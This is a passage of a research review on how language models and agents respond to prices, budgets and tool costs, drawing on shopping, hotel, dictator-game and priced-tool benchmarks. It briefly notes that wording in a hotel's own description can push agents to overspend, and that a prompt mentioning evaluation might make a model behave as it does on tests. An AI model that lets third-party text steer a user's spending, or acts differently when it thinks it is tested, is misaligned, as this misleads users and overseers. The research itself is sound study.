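| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | +0.08 | −2.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | +0.05 | −2.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | +0.36 | −5.64 |

None of the elasticities with the ordinary-shopper prompt differed reliably from zero. The models could read the price tags almost perfectly, but with this prompt they chose by product and ignored the price. The budget prompt mentioned price tags, which may explain some of the change. Its phrase "on a tight budget" also makes the experimenter's expectation obvious, so a demand effect could produce the same pattern.

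Kim and colleagues compare the budget results with an average elasticity of −2.62 from published studies of brand sales, and two of the models came close to it. But that average describes customers in general, most of whom were presumably not on a tight budget, so the match is weaker evidence of humanlike shopping than it seems. Haiku 5.5 gave a valid answer on only 66% of the shelves with the budget prompt, compared with 86% without it, so its elasticities with and without the prompt come from somewhat different sets of shelves.

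All three models favoured the letter A and products near the top of the picture. If low prices had happened to fall on those products more often, these preferences could have appeared in the figures above as a preference for low prices. Kim and colleagues checked for this error with a placebo fit. They fitted the same equation to the models' choices from shelves without price tags, using the prices that the tags would have shown. The models could not have responded to prices they never saw, so the true price effect was zero. The estimates fell between −0.13 and +0.21, and all their intervals included zero.

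The placebo fit makes it unlikely that letters or positions created the large elasticities. It does not test the effect of the budget phrase, because the researchers did not use that phrase on the untagged shelves. A placebo sentence would test whether any added description of the shopper changes the choices.

Mohammadi's results in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), a working paper since updated with newer models, are a good reason to run that control. Mohammadi offered Gemma 4 12B a choice between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350, and it chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. Adding "You are a consumer", which doesn't mention money, lowered this to 0.562, and even five blank lines after the question lowered it to 0.593. Describing the consumer as budget-conscious raised it almost to 1. An experimenter who compared only the two consumer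 prompts would attribute the whole rise from 0.562 to the budget description, although the model already preferred the cheaper flight when the prompt described nobody.

The effect of tone is no more predictable. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200 price in 1,024 versions of the question that differed in wording and layout. The word made Muse Glimmer, another open model, more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and made no difference in the rest. A test that used a single version could therefore have found an effect in either direction.

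Kim and colleagues also ran a simpler test of thrift. They put the same product on the shelf twice, at 0.8 and 1.25 times its list price. A shopper on a tight budget has no reason to buy the more expensive copy, but when Qwen3.8-Flash chose one of the two, it took the cheaper one only 58.7% of the time. Its elasticity on the ordinary shelves implies about 75%. A bias toward certain letters and positions may account for some of the gap. Still, a model can produce a convincing demand curve across many shelves and often fail to choose the cheaper of two identical products.

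### How choices become a willingness to pay

An elasticity describes the response to a price, but a company may want to know how much extra a model would spend on a particular feature. Researchers estimate this from repeated choices. Suppose a model chooses between hotel rooms, and the following score describes how attractive each room is to it:

score = 2 × *club* − 0.004 × *price*

Here *club* is 1 if the guest can use the hotel's club and 0 otherwise. In a logit model, the probability of choosing the first room is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is its score minus the other room's score. A room with the club for HK$2,400 scores 2 − 0.004 × 400 = 0.4 more than a room without it for HK$2,000, so the language model chooses it 60% of the time. At HK$2,500, the higher price offsets the club and the language model is equally likely to choose either room, so the club is worth HK$500. In general, willingness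 to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed, which here is 2/0.004.

If both coefficients double, the model chooses the HK$2,400 room 69% of the time instead of 60%, but the club is still worth HK$500. Taking the ratio removes differences in how consistently models choose. It also makes the estimate unstable when a model barely responds to price, because the denominator is then close to zero.

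*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three models that chose between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel for a user. The value of club access was HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$437 for human guests in an earlier study. The prompt described the club at unusual length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers said only that the user had access, the value fell to roughly half for all three models. When they then added a passage about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water to the description of the harbour view, the value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

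Reusens and colleagues attribute these shifts partly to the length of the descriptions, but the edits also changed the content. A guest may reasonably pay more for breakfast, or for a view of sunsets rather than a "harbour view" of unknown quality. Adding equally long text about something irrelevant, such as how the hotel got its name, would isolate the effect of length. Until someone runs that control, an experimenter who offers an agent two paid tools should describe them in equal detail and in the same tone.

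The same study shows how the ratio can fail. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated value for the club rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. This is probably because Gemini had almost stopped responding to price, which made the denominator tiny. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so there was no trade-off to estimate.

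### Different models, different bookings

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) compared 28 models on 3,600 choices among hotels in New York. The prompt was to book a hotel, with no information about a budget or the guest's tastes. Five models nearly always chose the first hotel listed, which left no preferences to measure. Twenty-one of the other 23 clearly favoured lower prices.

A model can therefore respond to a price without being asked to save money, though the models in the supermarket did not. The size of the price differences may explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues moved each product's price by at most a quarter, while Kireyev's hotels ranged from $45 to $1,650 a night. Kireyev also presented only two or three options, in text.

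To compare the models, Kireyev used the same ratio to calculate how much each would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, but this time took the logarithm of the price. An extra $10 therefore mattered more for a cheap room than for an expensive one, and the value of a review point depended on the room's price. At $250 a night, the values ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Models in the same family also differed, with values of $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for its Mini version and $500 for its Nano version. On identical two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393.

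The dollar figures depend heavily on how the researcher asks. When Kireyev had Phi-4 Mini reason before answering, the dollar value it placed on a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. Adding a mild description of the client raised Gemma2 9B's value from $70 to $215. The ranking of the six models Kireyev retested was more stable, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing how much models favor quality than for measuring what any of them would pay for it.

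Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the eight most price-sensitive models in these bookings, although its votes on the water tax had not responded to price. The hotel task made it compare two prices, while the tax vote made it accept or reject one. That may explain the difference, but either way, neither result shows a general sensitivity to price that an experimenter could expect to see again with a token budget.

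Older models were similarly erratic about payments to a user. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide whether a user should accept money in return for an inconvenience. As the payment increased, most models switched from no to yes at a fairly sharp threshold. For an hour's wait, the threshold was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But translating the offer into Chinese raised the threshold for Llama 3.3 70B from €0.96 to more than €1,000. A sharp threshold under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model has a stable price.

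### Recognising a textbook problem

A model may also produce the expected economic behaviour because its training data described the experiment. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility with the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. One player offers another a share of a pot of money. If the second player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the open models in the study offered close to half, at least when they played the first player themselves.

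Their explanations often referred to published research. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40% to 50% are "commonly accepted". That is a sensible reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in the dictator game, where the first player does better if the offer is refused. Phi 4 had apparently recalled the lesson of one textbook problem and applied it to another, which suggests that the payoffs in the prompt had limited influence on its answer.

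Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position, and receives the full market value if the buyer refuses. The payoffs are the same as before, but the models' offers generally moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell to zero. The researchers think, based on the models' written reasoning, that the disguise worked partly because it steered the models away from the academic literature.

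Besides making the game harder to recognise, the disguise turned a considerate act, sharing a windfall with another player, into a bad trade, giving a buyer an unnecessary discount. Someone who had never heard of the dictator game might therefore also offer less in the second version. Cook and colleagues say they did not try to separate knowledge from preference. One way to do so would be to keep the currency trade but call it a dictator game, much as Bose named the Asch experiment. If the offers rose again, recall would be the more likely explanation.

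The role a prompt assigns can affect a model's choices as much as the story does. With identical payoffs, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when it advised the first player, but offered about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and gave it that player's role. Results from models that advise a household on a tax may therefore not carry over to models that spend their own budget.

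### Should a shopping assistant respond to the words?

A purchasing assistant may be right to respond to the phrase "on a tight budget", although this has so far counted as a complication. The assistant spends a customer's money, so how much a price should matter depends on the customer's circumstances, which it learns from the prompt. If it bought the cheapest shampoo for everyone, it would be too thrifty for many customers. Kim and colleagues therefore require a model to respond to prices as a shopper with the stated profile would, and by that standard the change in elasticity is a success.

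This is a strong argument about what assistants should do, and it means that indifference to price under a neutral prompt is not necessarily a defect. But the result is still not evidence of cost-sensitivity, because the customer's balance never changed. An assistant could pick low-priced items in every separate question and still overspend on a real shopping trip because it lost track of the total.

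A model can also follow a stated budget badly. Reusens and colleagues point out that even a student short of money might pay slightly more for a room with free cancellation, because it could save money if plans change. Gemini never did this, because it always took the cheaper room. When they combined the business traveller with three examples of expensive past choices, Gemini made the opposite mistake and favoured higher prices for their own sake.

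An assistant that responds readily to wording can also be influenced by people other than the customer. Its prompt includes the hotel's description of the view as well as the customer's sentence about the budget. In the sunset experiment, a few flattering sentences made two of the models willing to spend more than four times as much on the view.

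## Do agents buy differently when tool prices or budgets change?

A model that picks one hotel or one bottle of shampoo never has to make later purchases with less money. Several research teams have given agents a set of priced tools and a series of purchases to make. In nearly all of their experiments, the price in the prompt and the price charged to the account changed together, so the results cannot show whether agents responded to the charge or to the stated price. Most of the agents did spend less when tools cost more, but they often gave up useful purchases or kept useless ones.

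### The price of a search

In *To Call or Not to Call*, six open models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations, and could run a web search before writing each paragraph. The imaginary budget for all 500 names was $10,000, enough for 500 searches at $20 each, 200 at $50, or one at $10,000. The prompt included running totals of the paragraphs written and the searches made. One version also stated how many searches the model could still afford, while the other left the model to work this out.

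The researchers let models keep searching after their money ran out, so the search counts reflect the models' own restraint. When the prompt gave the number of searches left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still bought more than they could afford. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even at prices above $50, and Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 responded only weakly to price. When the models had to work out how many searches they had left, none of them regulated how much it searched.

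The missing calculation was short. A model that has made 120 searches at $50 each has spent $6,000 and can afford 80 more. Leftover money had no use in this experiment, so the price mattered only because it limited how many searches a model could buy. A model that did not work out that limit could not adjust to the price. The result is therefore consistent with both poor bookkeeping and indifference to cost.

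Both versions of the prompt told the model to search only when it needed outside information, which may explain some of the overspending. Suppose a model does not recognise 300 of the names and its budget covers 200 searches. If it treats the rule as permission to look up all 300, it will go 100 searches over budget.

Some of the compliance may also have occurred because some models searched less even without a price. With no price in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 30% of the names and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 56%, compared with 92% for Gemma and 95% for the other Qwen model. At $50 per search, the budget covered 40% of the questions, so GPT-OSS-120B could have searched at its usual rate without overspending. The budget limited that model only at higher prices.

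### Which questions deserve a search?

*To Call or Not to Call* also provides a benchmark for how well a search budget is spent. The researchers scored each paragraph by the share of its claims that were correct, once with a search and once without, and took the difference as the gain from searching. If the budget allows K searches, the best allocation uses them on the K questions with the largest positive gains.

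Suppose five questions arrive in order, with gains from searching of 0.1, −0.4, 0.6, 0 and 0.3, and the budget allows two searches. The best allocation is to search on the third and fifth questions, for a total gain of 0.9. A model that searches on every question uses its two searches on the first two and loses 0.3. The researchers counted only a model's first K searches, where K is the budget, so they would also have scored this model at −0.3.

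A model's score can fall after a search. Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B correctly described "Sky Blue" as a colour. After a search, it wrote mostly about Coventry City, an English football club with a similar nickname, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58.

All six models consistently fell short of the benchmark. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B gained the most from their searches, while Llama and Mistral gained less despite searching more. When the budget covered very few searches, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama and Mistral sometimes found the most valuable question, but their choices moved much further from the best allocation as the budget grew. Information about cost did not help the models choose, and most gained slightly more when the prompt left it out. The difference was larger for Llama and Mistral.

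The benchmark is harsh because it uses the result of every search in advance, whereas a model has to decide whether to search on the tenth question before it has seen the eleventh. Some of the shortfall is therefore unavoidable. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's internal activity to predict which questions the model could not answer alone, and gave the searches to the questions it ranked highest. With searches for 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma's average score from 0.67 to 0.71 and left GPT-OSS-120B's unchanged at 0.72. The classifier still had an advantage over the models, because it could rank all the questions before using any searches.

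The study's results on prices and budgets cover only the six open models. The study also tested GPT-5.5, but without a budget. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the names and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. Searching for the best selection of names, 39% of them, would have scored 0.94. A stronger model can evidently also search for the wrong names, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a price.

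### Over budget with the balance in view

Agents can also break a budget even when they see an exact balance after every purchase. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 credits and about 20 tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 credits. One version left out all information about cost. The other listed the prices and reported the amount spent and remaining after each call, but did not block calls that exceeded the remaining balance.

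| Model | Costs shown | Tasks within budget | Average spent | Average price per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 34.5% | 102.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 67.2% | 43.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | No | 24.7% | 145.8 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 87.6% | 38.1 | 20.1 |

The random prices average 27.5 credits, so an agent that cannot see them should pay about that much per call, and both models did. When the models could see the prices, both chose cheaper tools, which is good evidence that seeing the prices affected which tools they bought as well as how much they bought.

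Most of the saving, however, came from making fewer tool calls. Dividing average spending by average price gives a rough number of calls per task, which fell from 3.6 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 5.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5 nano. The move to cheaper tools may also be partly a side effect of a low balance, because an agent with 12 credits left can buy only tools priced at 12 or less. Since the prices, the budget and the running balance all appeared together, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the change.

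One failed run shows that an agent can mention its remaining credits without staying within them. The user wanted Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent bought the cash flow for 38 credits, wrote that it would use the remaining 12 on the balance sheet, and then called a tool that cost 23. The run ended 11 credits over budget, although the agent could see both the price and how many credits it had left.

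A cheaper combination of tools would have supplied all three statements for 9, 11 and 23 credits, or 43 in total. Liu and colleagues found this combination with a planning system that simulates the rest of an agent's plan before a purchase, estimates how likely each call is to succeed, and blocks plans that would probably cost too much. With this system, GPT-5 nano solved 76.0% of the tasks within budget, compared with 48.5% when it was only shown its costs. Its average spending fell from 38.1 credits to 29.2. The unaided agent could therefore have solved more tasks with fewer credits, so its small budget was not the only thing limiting it.

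In another test, Liu and colleagues changed the prices of the tools that the original benchmark marks as relevant to each task, from a 50% discount to a 50% increase. Among agents that were only shown their costs, success varied strongly with these prices. But success is a poor measure of how an agent responds to prices, because more expensive tools make some tasks harder to finish within budget even for an agent that chooses perfectly. The share of purchases that went to the repriced tools would be more informative.

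### An expensive search worth buying

An agent that buys less when its budget is small may still be choosing badly, so it helps to know in advance which purchases a task requires. In EcoAgent-Bench, which Wu and colleagues built around this idea, some questions require an expensive search and others need only a cheap one. The prices are in abstract units.

| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
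| Look for a tool | 8 |
| Search local documents by keyword | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search the web | 70 |
| Commission deep research | 260 |
| Ask a person on call | 520 |

Deep research hands the question to another agent, which searches repeatedly. To define a good decision, Wu and colleagues use a utility function in which *C* is the total cost, *B* is the budget, *R* is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight on each unit spent:

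- *U* = *R* − λ*C* if the answer is correct and *C* ≤ *B*
- *U* = −λ*C* if the answer is wrong and *C* ≤ *B*
- *U* = −∞ if *C* > *B*

On 115 of the questions, the agent could reach a necessary fact only through deep research, and the full route to the answer cost about 322 units. If a correct answer is worth 1,000 and λ is 1, an agent with a budget of 370 that takes this route and answers correctly gets 1,000 − 322 = 678. One that spends 82 units on cheaper searches and gives up gets −82. With a budget of 202, the agent can't afford the full route, so its best choice is to stop early. An agent guided by its budget should therefore never buy deep research at 202 and nearly always buy it at 370.

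GPT-5.4 bought it for none of the 115 questions with a budget of 202, for one with a budget of 370, and for three with a budget of 644. The prompt and the account changed together here too, but that matters less because neither the larger figure in the prompt nor the extra money had much effect.

The reason is less clear. GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of these runs, so it usually stopped before it could discover that the cheap evidence was incomplete. An agent that doesn't know it needs an expensive search has no reason to check whether it can afford one. Whether it should buy also depends on the value of a correct answer. If *R* were 300 in the example, paying 322 for the answer would give −22, so it would be better to spend nothing. Experimenters should therefore tell the agent what success is worth if they want to count a refusal to buy as a mistake.

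Wu and colleagues also varied the budget on 72 questions whose answers appeared in ordinary search results. The table shows the average number of units each model spent per question.

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when their budgets were larger. The elasticity formula from the animal experiments can measure this response if budget replaces price. Between the smallest and largest budgets, a 1% larger budget went with about 0.6% more spending for GPT-5.4, 0.5% for Gemini and 0.3% for Sonnet. Sonnet and Gemini spent less under the smallest budget but still exceeded it on average.

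Larger budgets did not lead to better choices. Gemini bought deep research for one of the 72 questions at each of the two smaller budgets and for 14 at the largest, but none of those questions required it. Sonnet bought it once, at the largest budget, and GPT-5.4 never did. Each model attempted each question only once per budget, so the difference between one and three purchases by GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, though Gemini's rise from one to 14 is much less likely to be due to chance.

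### Staying within a budget without using it

Wu and colleagues distinguish staying within a budget from using it to decide what to do. To use it this way, an agent must judge as it works whether it has enough evidence to answer and whether its remaining budget covers the next action.

| | Next action affordable | Next action unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence | Answer | Answer |
| Not enough evidence | Buy if the likely benefit exceeds the price | Try something cheaper, or admit that the answer is missing |

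A larger budget should change an agent's choice only when the agent lacks evidence. With a larger budget, GPT-5.4 hardly changed its use of deep research on questions that required it, while Gemini bought more deep research on questions that did not. An agent could do either and still stay within its budget, and total spending would not reveal either pattern.

Low spending can mean that an agent gives up early. Across all 304 tasks in EcoAgent-Bench, GPT-5.4 spent the least, an average of 97 units per task, compared with 207 for Sonnet and 268 for Gemini. But it gave a correct answer within budget, after consulting the evidence, on only 3.9% of the tasks. Sonnet did so on 24.0% and Gemini on 17.4%. When average spending is divided by the success rate, GPT-5.4 spent the most per success, about 2,500 units, compared with 860 for Sonnet and 1,540 for Gemini.

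An agent can also spend heavily and still decline to answer. Of the 294 tasks that had an answer, GPT-5.4 declined 47% for lack of evidence, and Gemini, which spent the most, declined 59%.

An agent that spends indiscriminately can also have a high success rate. To check their benchmark, Wu and colleagues wrote simple programs that followed fixed rules and received the correct answer once they had made a suitable purchase. A program that always chose the expensive option succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but only 12% of those that mainly called for saving, because it kept exceeding the budget. The researchers therefore also report each agent's success rate on the group of tasks it handles worse, either those that mainly call for spending or those that mainly call for saving. An agent that always buys or never buys cannot score high on this measure. The three models scored between 3.6% and 7.3%.

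The failures need different remedies. A better search engine won't help an agent that never buys the necessary search, and a larger budget won't help one that buys it but misreads the results. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs a record of each purchase and of the evidence the agent had at the time.

Newer models did better in a separate part of the study, where agents used command-line software to work in a folder of files. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 65.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 56.2%. But these agents saw a different price list, and the researchers calculated their costs afterwards from running time and changes to files, so the results cannot show whether either model responds to prices. GPT-5.4 is the most recent model named in the study's budget comparisons. The accounting experiment with Claude Fable 5 varied the budget for a newer model, but its reported results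 were total spending and scores, not choices between priced tools.

Agents may also underspend because they treat any mention of a budget as a reason to spend less. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks with coupons. When the customer set a maximum, 85% of baskets stayed under it, and when the customer gave an explicit range, 87% fell within it. When the customer asked to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% came close enough, and the others often cost too little. The agents seem to have treated the target as an upper limit, which a test with only maximum budgets would have scored as good budgeting.

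### When prices change halfway through

An unannounced price change during a task comes closer to testing cost-sensitivity, because the charge changes while the agent's original instructions stay the same. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test as part of a larger study of ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The models had to plan parts of a trip, such as where to stay, at the lowest total cost, and had no budget to allocate. *CostBench* treats budget allocation as a separate skill, since an agent that minimises cost should spend as little as the task requires however much money it has.

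Each task consisted of steps that the model had to complete in order. It could buy a tool for a single step or a bundle that covered several consecutive steps. A single-step tool cost between 15 and 25 units, and a bundle cost the sum of its steps' prices plus or minus a small random amount. The researchers removed the bundle that covered the entire task, which left 15 ways to cover a five-step task and 127 ways to cover an eight-step task. A model passed if it bought exactly the cheapest combination.

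With stable prices, GPT-5 found the cheapest route in 95.5% of the five-step tasks and 74.8% of the eight-step ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 83.7% on five steps to 35.2% on eight. Claude Sonnet 4 found the cheapest route in 59.8% of the five-step tasks, and GPT-4o in 13.7%.

These scores make the weaker models look more wasteful than they were. The random amounts had a standard deviation of only 0.1 units, while a five-step task cost about 100. Excluding runs with repeated or unnecessary calls, GPT-4o paid on average 0.23 units more than the minimum, or roughly a quarter of 1%. Few people would compare 15 routes to save that much. The models found the cheapest route more often when the price differences were larger, as expected if prices influenced their choices. However, the prompt had told them to minimise cost, so they were also following an instruction.

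The researchers then changed the prices partway through some tasks without announcing it. GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest route fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version of the test, GPT-5 succeeded 34.9% of the time. On seven-step tasks, Gemini's rate fell from around 45% to about 10% after three price changes, and Qwen3-14B's fell to zero after two.

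Announced changes hurt the strongest models less. When a tool became unavailable and the model was told, GPT-5 and Gemini lost only about 5 to 10 points, even though this altered the cheapest route more than the price changes did. *CostBench* suggests that the models struggled to notice the new prices. That is plausible, but the lack of notice cannot fully explain the difference, because the benchmark also removed some bundles without notice and the effect was less consistent. Removing bundles leaves fewer routes to compare, whereas changing prices leaves just as many and makes earlier comparisons out of date.

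The models may have responded to the new charges even though their scores fell. If a price change makes two of a model's planned bundles too expensive and the model replaces only one, it has responded to the change but fails the test, as does a model that replaces neither. A model that ignores prices can still pass if the cheapest route stays the same. To measure cost-sensitivity, the researchers would have to compare how often a model buys the affected tools with and without the price change, much as Chen and colleagues compared the share of exchange tokens that capuchins spent on apple.

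## Does announcing a budget change behaviour beyond enforcing it?

An operator who caps an agent's spending also has to decide whether to tell the agent about the cap. Most of the experiments with priced tools both imposed a cap and announced it. Nabi and colleagues separated the two in an experiment on agents that repair faulty programs. They kept the cap fixed and changed one sentence in the prompt. Agents that were told about the cap solved no more tasks than agents that read an unrelated sentence instead.

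### One cap, three prompts

The main test used 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. On every turn, the agent wrote a complete new version of the program. Software then ran hidden tests on it and reported only how many it had passed. The model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model for programming. A ledger counted all the text the model read and wrote on each turn against the budget. Before each call, the ledger also set aside 512 tokens for the reply, much as Nolasque and colleagues' ledger did.

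Nabi and colleagues set the caps from practice runs on other programs. The medium cap, 1,532 tokens, was meant to cover two attempts. Three groups of runs, or arms, had this cap. The silent arm's prompt didn't mention it, the announced arm's prompt stated it, and the placebo arm's prompt instead had a sentence of similar length that called the task "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations". Two more arms had no cap except a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, though the prompt in one of them still stated a budget of 1,532. Each arm included four attempts at every program, for 544 runs.

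| Arm | Enforced cap | Added sentence | Runs solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | None | None | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Stated only | None | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Silent | 1,532 | None | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | 1,532 | Unrelated | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Announced | 1,532 | Budget | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The next table gives the differences between arms in percentage points, with the range of values that fits the data reasonably well.

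| Comparison | Difference in runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Announced minus placebo | −2.8 | −6.2 to +0.7 |
| Announced minus silent | +4.4 | +0.7 to +8.1 |
| Placebo minus silent | +7.2 | +4.0 to +10.5 |
| Silent minus no budget | −20.0 | −25.0 to −15.4 |
| Stated only minus no budget | +2.9 | +0.7 to +5.1 |

Compared with saying nothing, announcing the cap raised success by 4.4 points, with an interval that excludes zero, and reduced the tokens per solved run by 11%. A placebo sentence that contained nothing an agent could plan with raised success by 7.2 points and reduced the tokens per solved run by 16%. The gain from announcing the cap therefore can't be attributed to the budget information. Without the placebo arm, the results would have suggested that agents plan better when they know their budget.

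Nabi and colleagues named the comparison of announcement with placebo in advance as their main test. They had also decided that an effect smaller than 10 points would not matter in practice, and the whole interval falls within that margin. The margin is generous, since 10 points is half the drop in success that the cap itself caused. The data are compatible with an announcement lowering success by six points, but not with a substantial benefit.

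### A smaller cap and other wordings

The researchers retested smaller caps because, in an early test on 18 other programs, announcing the tightest cap had seemed to raise success by 7.4 points, a difference of four runs with 54 runs per arm. The follow-up used the 136 programs, a cap of 1,000 tokens and 408 runs per arm. The silent and announced arms each solved 57.4%, and the placebo arm solved 61.5%. Announcing the cap was 4.2 points worse than the placebo, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2. This is much better evidence that the early gain was noise than that announcing a cap does harm. The evidence of harm is weak because the interval barely excludes zero and this is one of several secondary comparisons that the researchers did not adjust for multiple testing.

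Other versions of the announcement did no better. Agents solved 58.0% of runs when a line reported the remaining balance on every turn, compared with 58.7% when a neutral line appeared in the same place. They solved 56.5% when instructed to plan within the budget, and 54.3% when warned that the attempt would end if they exceeded it. The original sentence also overstated the usable budget. The ledger held back 512 tokens for the next reply, so an agent with a stated budget of 1,532 could be refused a call with several hundred tokens left. When the prompt stated the usable amount instead, agents solved 58.7%. Each of these arms had only 138 runs, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

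### What did the placebo sentence do?

Nabi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that any added sentence changes the model's output, whatever its content. Other small models have shown similar results. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small model trained on French and tested in English. A list of relevant vocabulary before each question raised its scores by 2.33 points, and a list of unrelated statements raised them by 2.60. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, had small programming models retry problems they had failed. They passed the public tests in 10 of 40 hard cases when given real information about their errors, and in 12 when given a placebo that kept the form of the feedback but removed its content.

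The results at the tight cap fit this explanation less well. If any added sentence helps, the announcement should have raised success there too, but success was exactly the same as with no added sentence. Perhaps the extra sentence raised success by about four points and the budget information lowered it by about four. Or perhaps the announcement had no effect and something in the placebo's content helped. The experiment used only one placebo sentence, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

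The placebo sentence contained no information about the budget, but it could still have affected the model's behaviour. It mentioned an evaluation, which might lead a model to behave as it does on tests, and it repeated that the job was program repair. The word "automated" could matter more than either, because it implies that no person will read the reply. A model might therefore leave out explanations, and under a token cap, shorter replies leave more room for a second attempt. The neutral line used as a control for the running balance has the same problem, because it also mentioned automated evaluation.

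The placebo arm averaged 602 tokens, against 630 in the silent arm. This is consistent with shorter replies, but the average would also fall because more runs succeeded early. The length of the first reply would be a better measure, and the researchers kept every transcript. They also propose repeating the experiment with neutral sentences of different lengths, tones and topics.

Part of the 7.2-point difference may be random variation. The silent arm solved 57.4% of runs under the tight cap but 53.5% under the medium one, while the placebo and announced arms hardly changed between the two caps. The medium cap left more room for a second attempt and should not have made agents worse, so the silent arm's result there may be low by chance. At the tight cap, the placebo arm's advantage over the silent arm was about four points.

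### What the cap cost and saved

Enforcing the cap mattered far more than any sentence in the prompt. It lowered success by 20.0 points on the main set of programs and by 23.6 on the smaller set, where success was the same with the announcement as with the placebo. In each capped arm, all 544 runs either solved the task or were ended by the cap, so no agent gave up early or used up its ten turns. An announcement could therefore help only by getting the agent to write a correct program sooner.

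The cap also reduced the tokens per solved run nearly twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179. Most of that reduction came from ending runs that were going to fail anyway, and its size depends heavily on the hidden ceiling. In the arm with no budget, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they reached the ceiling. A quarter of runs at close to 40,000 tokens each would account for almost all of the average of 10,088. With a ceiling of 20,000, the reduction would have been roughly half as large.

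The arm with a stated budget and no cap comes closest to isolating the effect of the words. Its prompt gave a total of 1,532 tokens, but the agents used six times that on average. They averaged 807 fewer tokens than agents with no stated budget because slightly more of them succeeded. Fifteen fewer runs reached the 40,000-token ceiling, a difference of about 1,100 tokens per run (15 × 40,000 / 544), which is more than enough to explain the drop without any thrift. The success rate rose by 2.9 points, but there was no placebo comparison, so this gain could be another effect of adding a sentence.

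The results don't show that the model ignored its budget, because agents had no ordinary way to stop at the limit. After each failed test, the software asked for another program, and an agent could stop only by sending three replies without any code.

### Showing agents how many calls remain

An earlier study, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found clear benefits from showing agents their budget. It limited tool calls instead of tokens. After each call, its Budget Tracker added a short block of text with the number of calls used and remaining. The comparison agents had the same limits but no display.

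The main experiments tested models on web research. With up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, the display improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. The table shows results with other limits and tasks.

| Task and model | Calls allowed | Solved without display | Solved with display | Average calls without and with display |
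|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 searches, 10 page visits | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 and 9.6 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 and 5.4 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 and 6.8 |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 and 45.7 |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 and 55.1 |

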